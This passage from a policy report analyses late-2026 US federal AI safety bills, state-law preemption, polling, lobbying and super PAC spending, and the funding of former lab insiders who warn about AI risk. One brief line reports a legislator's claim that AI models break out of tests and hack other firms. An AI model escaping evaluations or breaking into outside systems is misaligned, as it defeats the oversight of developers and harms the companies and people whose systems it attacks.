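|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards before release or internal use |
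| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |
| Stage in early December | Revised since its July introduction | Introduced | Discussion draft |

Schiff's bill has the clearest connection to the September warnings. On 13 September, he opened *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) with that week's "news and warnings" and called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Less than three months later, he introduced a bill that relies on independent evaluators. But he credited industry executives as well as experts, said he had been hearing about the threat to humanity for years, and mentioned already having several AI proposals. Coxon probably helped persuade him that the time was right to act on a subject he already knew.

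The SAFE AI Act's sponsors gave two reasons for it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Don Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs cited only the incidents, pointing out that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other firms. Beyer's experts presumably include Coxon, but also Hinton, Kokotajlo and everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

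One provision does look like something lab staff wanted. It would let CAISI make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models, and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo had proposed to the Senate that labs cut the compute they use for research, which is one such input. But the July statement, which had 1,300 signatures, had already asked for ways to pace automated research, so it is at least as likely a source of the provision as his testimony.

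The same bill might take effect too late for the danger it addresses. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other rules would start only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed the bill on its first day in January 2027, those rules would not apply until July 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency orders when it appeared.

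### Federal override of state law

Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, which is called *preemption*. This could matter to former insiders as much as any new federal rule, because a weak federal law that overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act would leave the labs with fewer obligations than they have now.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws have steadily asked for less. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have overridden only state laws about developing AI models, and only for three years. Their July bill narrowed the override further, to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act. By December none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger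 state laws. Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

Coxon's resignation cannot have caused the first three steps, which came before it. The last step followed both a Democratic election win and the advocacy groups' letter of 16 September, which asked Congress to leave strong state laws alone. Trahan had already faced considerable criticism over the June version. The resignation may have made it harder to defend replacing state rules with weaker ones, but the trend was already more than a year old.

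Dropping the override also gave companies and many Republicans less reason to support the bill. They want a federal law mainly to avoid fifty different state ones, and Trahan's revised bill leaves every state free to go further. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act and had promoted uniform national standards, is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, although he and Trahan are still talking.

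### What is law

Congress had enacted none of these measures by early December 2026. The Kill Switch, FRONTIER and MONITOR bills and the bill to monitor self-improving AI will lapse in January unless they pass by then, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. The accord and the auditing deadlines are voluntary. In June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September he signed another requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The second order is binding, but it only changes what agencies call the technology. Frontier labs' new legal duties specifically on catastrophic risk still come from California and, from January, New York.

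Some Democrats always meant to wait for the next Congress. Representative Joe Morelle told Solender in September that AI should be a top priority then, and his party will now control both chambers. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Trump might then veto it. He told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate alone.

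## Surveys and spending records

When Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, voters will care more about AI than they did a year earlier, and companies will be spending much more on lobbying about it. Polls and spending records cover the whole country, so they help readers judge how much a single resignation or hearing matters.

### What changed in the polls

Few published polls asked the same question before and after Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. The most useful series is in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats one question from March, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* goes back to 2023.

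| Pollster | Question, in brief | Earlier | September or October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026 | 16% in September, 21% in October |
| Navigator Research | AI needs more regulation | 60% in December 2025 | 66% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Much the same in March 2026 | 53% |
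| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

The priority people gave AI rose much more than their dislike of it. The share who put AI in their top five priorities grew by about half a point a month until August, then by five points a month. If each wave had about 1,000 people, Navigator's usual number, chance would seldom produce a monthly change of more than three or four points. Many people who were already uneasy about AI seem to have decided that the government should deal with it soon. Even so, AI only drew level with crime and taxes, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

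How worried people appear depends heavily on the question's wording. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly say yes, so the result doesn't mean that most Americans share Coxon's view that humanity will more likely than not lose control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order. The public therefore seems to fear misuse by people more than the loss of control that former insiders mainly warn about, although both fears are common.

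Worry about jobs was widespread well before Coxon spoke. Reuters and Ipsos found in August 2025 that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. No later poll in this report repeats that question, so any change since then is unknown. In October 2026 Navigator asked people for their top two concerns about AI, and 44% chose safety and security while 35% chose the economy. But the safety option combined scams and cyberattacks with AI threatening humanity, so people worried only about scams may have chosen it.

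Americans mostly want AI slowed and checked, not stopped. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Toner's and Saunders's proposals for outside testing are thus much closer to public opinion than Sanders's proposed pause.

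The parties are further apart on how serious AI's risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious in mid-September. If that gap widens, former lab staff will find it harder to recruit Republican cosponsors, regardless of the national average.

### Why Coxon can't take the credit

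If Navigator's slow trend from before August had continued, about 12% would have put AI in their top five by October. The actual figure was nine points higher, and Coxon is one of several possible causes. *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) lists other events from around the same time: Amodei called for slower development, Altman agreed with him, and OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on the Hugging Face break-in. Trump's "hoax" post, the White House accord and an election campaign full of arguments about data centres followed. Navigator's summary also doesn't give the exact dates of its September wave. If the interviews took place in the first week of the month, half of the rise since August came before Coxon resigned.

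Researchers can sometimes get around this problem when an event happens during a poll. They compare people interviewed the day before the event with people interviewed the day after, since little else has had time to change. A poll conducted from 6 to 10 September could have measured the first reaction to Coxon's thread if the pollster reached similar people each day. But Hubinger and other Anthropic staff backed Coxon almost at once, so this method would measure their combined effect. To separate the effects, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to see either Coxon's thread alone or the thread with his colleagues' replies.

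An earlier case shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Between those two polls, Hinton left Google and began warning the public, but ChatGPT also spread to millions of people. Over the next two years the figure hardly moved (51% in 2024, 50% in 2025), although Kokotajlo, Saunders and Toner were all speaking out by then. This is some evidence that former insiders do not shift general opinion much, at least without a new product or an alarming incident to point to.

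### How public worry reaches Congress

A former insider can influence legislators without meeting them, by raising public alarm that legislators then respond to. The best evidence for this is Schiff's study of posts about AI from 2017 to 2021. Schiff tested whether public posts helped predict what members of Congress later wrote, beyond what the members' own earlier messages predicted. They did, but this does not prove that the public influenced Congress. A new product, for example, might prompt voters to post first and members of Congress a few days later, without either group influencing the other.

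This route may work less well for warnings about extinction, because Schiff found this pattern only for the economic side of AI. Extinction warnings are closest to the messages he classed as ethical, where he found no public influence. But members of Congress talked openly about extinction in September 2026, so the pattern may no longer hold.

Congress may also misjudge public opinion. In a 2016 survey, the political scientists Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional staff to estimate their constituents' opinions. The staff were often badly wrong, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were further off. A poll showing 86% support for safety standards may therefore have little effect on an office that mostly hears from companies. Former insiders who bring local polling to a meeting could be more useful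 than those who bring only a forecast.

Few surveys of officials cover AI itself, and the best known is of local government. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A majority supported government oversight, and Republicans moved from minority to majority support between the two surveys. The results don't cover members of Congress and are old for this debate. But they are relevant to briefings for local bodies such as the New York City Council, because officials who feel uninformed are a good audience for a briefing.

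### Which messengers people believe

No published survey experiment appears to have compared former lab staff with executives, academics and officials as sources of warnings about AI. Polls on trust are a rough substitute. Navigator asked people to choose up to three groups they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48% choosing them, while 33% chose a new federal agency and 21% chose AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

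These results probably favour former insiders, but that depends on how people classify them. Some voters may see Kokotajlo as an independent expert who runs a nonprofit, while others see him as a man from OpenAI. Trusting people to regulate a technology is also different from believing their predictions about it. An inexpensive experiment could test how much the speaker's background matters by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the description of the speaker.

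There is better evidence on the effects of the message. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI causing human extinction, and others headlines about present harms or benefits. The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the complaint by the activists at the New York hearing that warnings of extinction distract the public, though not against their complaint that such warnings take up a council's limited time.

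### What the companies spend on lobbying

Federal law requires companies that lobby to report their lobbying spending every quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a total of about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. That is about $14,000 for each voting member of Congress, although some of the money went to lobbying the executive branch. Older technology companies spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

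digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and that OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Each had therefore spent only about $1.2 million in the first half of 2025.

The published totals do not quite match. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives second-quarter figures for those three companies that add up to $4.42 million. POGO's growth rate of 23% since that quarter implies about $6.1 million for that quarter. POGO may have counted some payments to outside lobbying firms that the other figures leave out. Spending rose quickly either way, but we can have little confidence in a precise growth rate.

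*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than the roughly $37 million the three companies have spent on all their federal lobbying since the start of 2024. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, was therefore wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. The side that wants stronger rules has plenty of money, but much of it comes from a frontier lab, which is a problem for former insiders who want to look independent.

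### How the elections ended

A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

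More than a quarter of that was spent for or against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Stan reports more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, while Earle puts spending by groups linked to Anthropic at $10 million. In every account, his supporters outspent Leading the Future, but he lost.

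Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but voters had not rejected AI regulation, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores has since argued that the spending drew more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He has reason to look for something good in his defeat, but the later polls are consistent with his claim. Other legislators may instead have concluded that sponsoring an AI bill can bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

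*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists results from November. The table includes selected races where AI money was prominent or a sponsor of a state AI law was running, and adds Bores.

| Candidate and race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (Democrat), New York 12th District primary; sponsored the RAISE Act | Over $8.1 million against, about $15 million for | Lost |
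| Manny Rutinel (Democrat), Colorado 8th District; sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law | $977,000 for him in the primary, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Darline Graham (Republican), South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (Republican), North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for in the primary, $612,000 against in the general election | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (Republican), Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for in the primary | Lost |

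Rutinel's win is encouraging for sponsors of AI laws, but Democrats did well across the country and he might have won without the money. The three Republicans lost in the same conditions. Public First had backed Marques, and Leading the Future had backed Graham and Buckhout, so neither network's views on AI explain the losses. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. The voters who turned against AI money seem to have been thinking at least partly about data centres being built near their homes.

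After Bores, the committees mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone on contested general election races. A committee that backs safe candidates can advertise a high success rate without changing any results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that was the model for the AI committees. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) describes the same pattern in state races, where technology money mostly helped Democrats in safe seats. However, Jackie Elward won an Assembly seat although a super PAC had spent nearly $4 million backing her opponent.

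Money may still buy influence over legislators who expect to need it or fear it will go to an opponent. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. Its record in November should make the threat less frightening, but an incumbent who saw what happened to Bores might still prefer not to risk its opposition.

### Who pays for the warnings

Former insiders also have financial interests. Kokotajlo's charity, the AI Futures Project, depends on donations. Its funders have included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Toner's employer, CSET, began with $55 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Brundage's AVERI has received support from Coefficient Giving and from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that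 would benefit if AI audits became routine.

Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Critics have therefore accused a small network of donors of promoting fear of AI that benefits a company in which some of them had a stake. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows which policies to support. Two years later David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Earle quotes the former diplomat James Lewis as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

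Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts smaller companies. The second point is strong, because a rule that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue can't shut out a new rival with no revenue. Requiring a federal licence before release might shut out new rivals, since a large company can withstand the delay more easily. Sacks's charge is therefore more plausible for some bills than for others.

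It doesn't fit Kokotajlo or Coxon well. Kokotajlo wants Anthropic to cut research from about half of its compute to a tenth, which would be unlikely to help the company. Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. He kept shares in OpenAI, so he stood to lose money if Congress took his advice, though he would gain if his warning hurt only Anthropic.

OpenAI has suspected a different rival, Elon Musk. In 2025, during its legal fight with him, it subpoenaed Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, and asked about Musk's involvement. Encode said that Musk did not fund it. That April, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. They argued that OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control of the company, but agreeing with Musk on that point is not evidence that he paid them.

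Donors can affect the debate without changing what anyone believes. Suppose five of ten former lab employees are worried about AI risk and five are not. If a foundation pays three of the worried ones to work on policy full-time, legislators will mostly hear from those three, even though all three are sincere and would say the same thing unpaid. Companies create the opposite imbalance when they pay lobbyists. The number of worried experts who visit a legislator is therefore weak evidence of what experts think, but a checkable claim about OpenAI's security is no less true because the person making it is funded.

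Aschenbrenner's financial interest is larger and more direct. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that his fund managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund bet on chipmakers, power companies and a few start-ups, including Anthropic. He profits if investors come to share his belief in rapid AI progress, so his forecasts now serve his business as well as inform the public. However, he published those forecasts, in *Situational Awareness*, before the fund made any of these investments.

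Kokotajlo was ready to lose OpenAI equity that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, but he may have kept it because OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity. If he still owns it, he has a financial reason to hope that OpenAI prospers, which would make his criticism of the company more credible.

### What witnesses have to disclose

The House of Representatives has a "Truth in Testimony" rule for witnesses from outside government. They must provide a CV and disclose any federal grants, federal contracts or payments from foreign governments that relate to the hearing's subject and date from roughly the past three years. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate has no equivalent rule for all its committees, but each committee can set its own.

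Even the House rule would leave most of the interests described here undisclosed. Kokotajlo would have to say that he runs the AI Futures Project but not who funds it, and Aschenbrenner would have to name his fund but not its holdings. Securities law makes large fund managers report their American-listed shares publicly every quarter, so an aide could look those up, but the filings leave out stakes in private companies such as Anthropic. Coxon would not have to mention his OpenAI shares, and a professor who owned Nvidia shares would not have to mention those either.

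The same gap helps the companies' allies. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke federal disclosure rules. A committee chair could fix the problem for witnesses without new legislation by asking each to list their AI shares and largest funders before the hearing.
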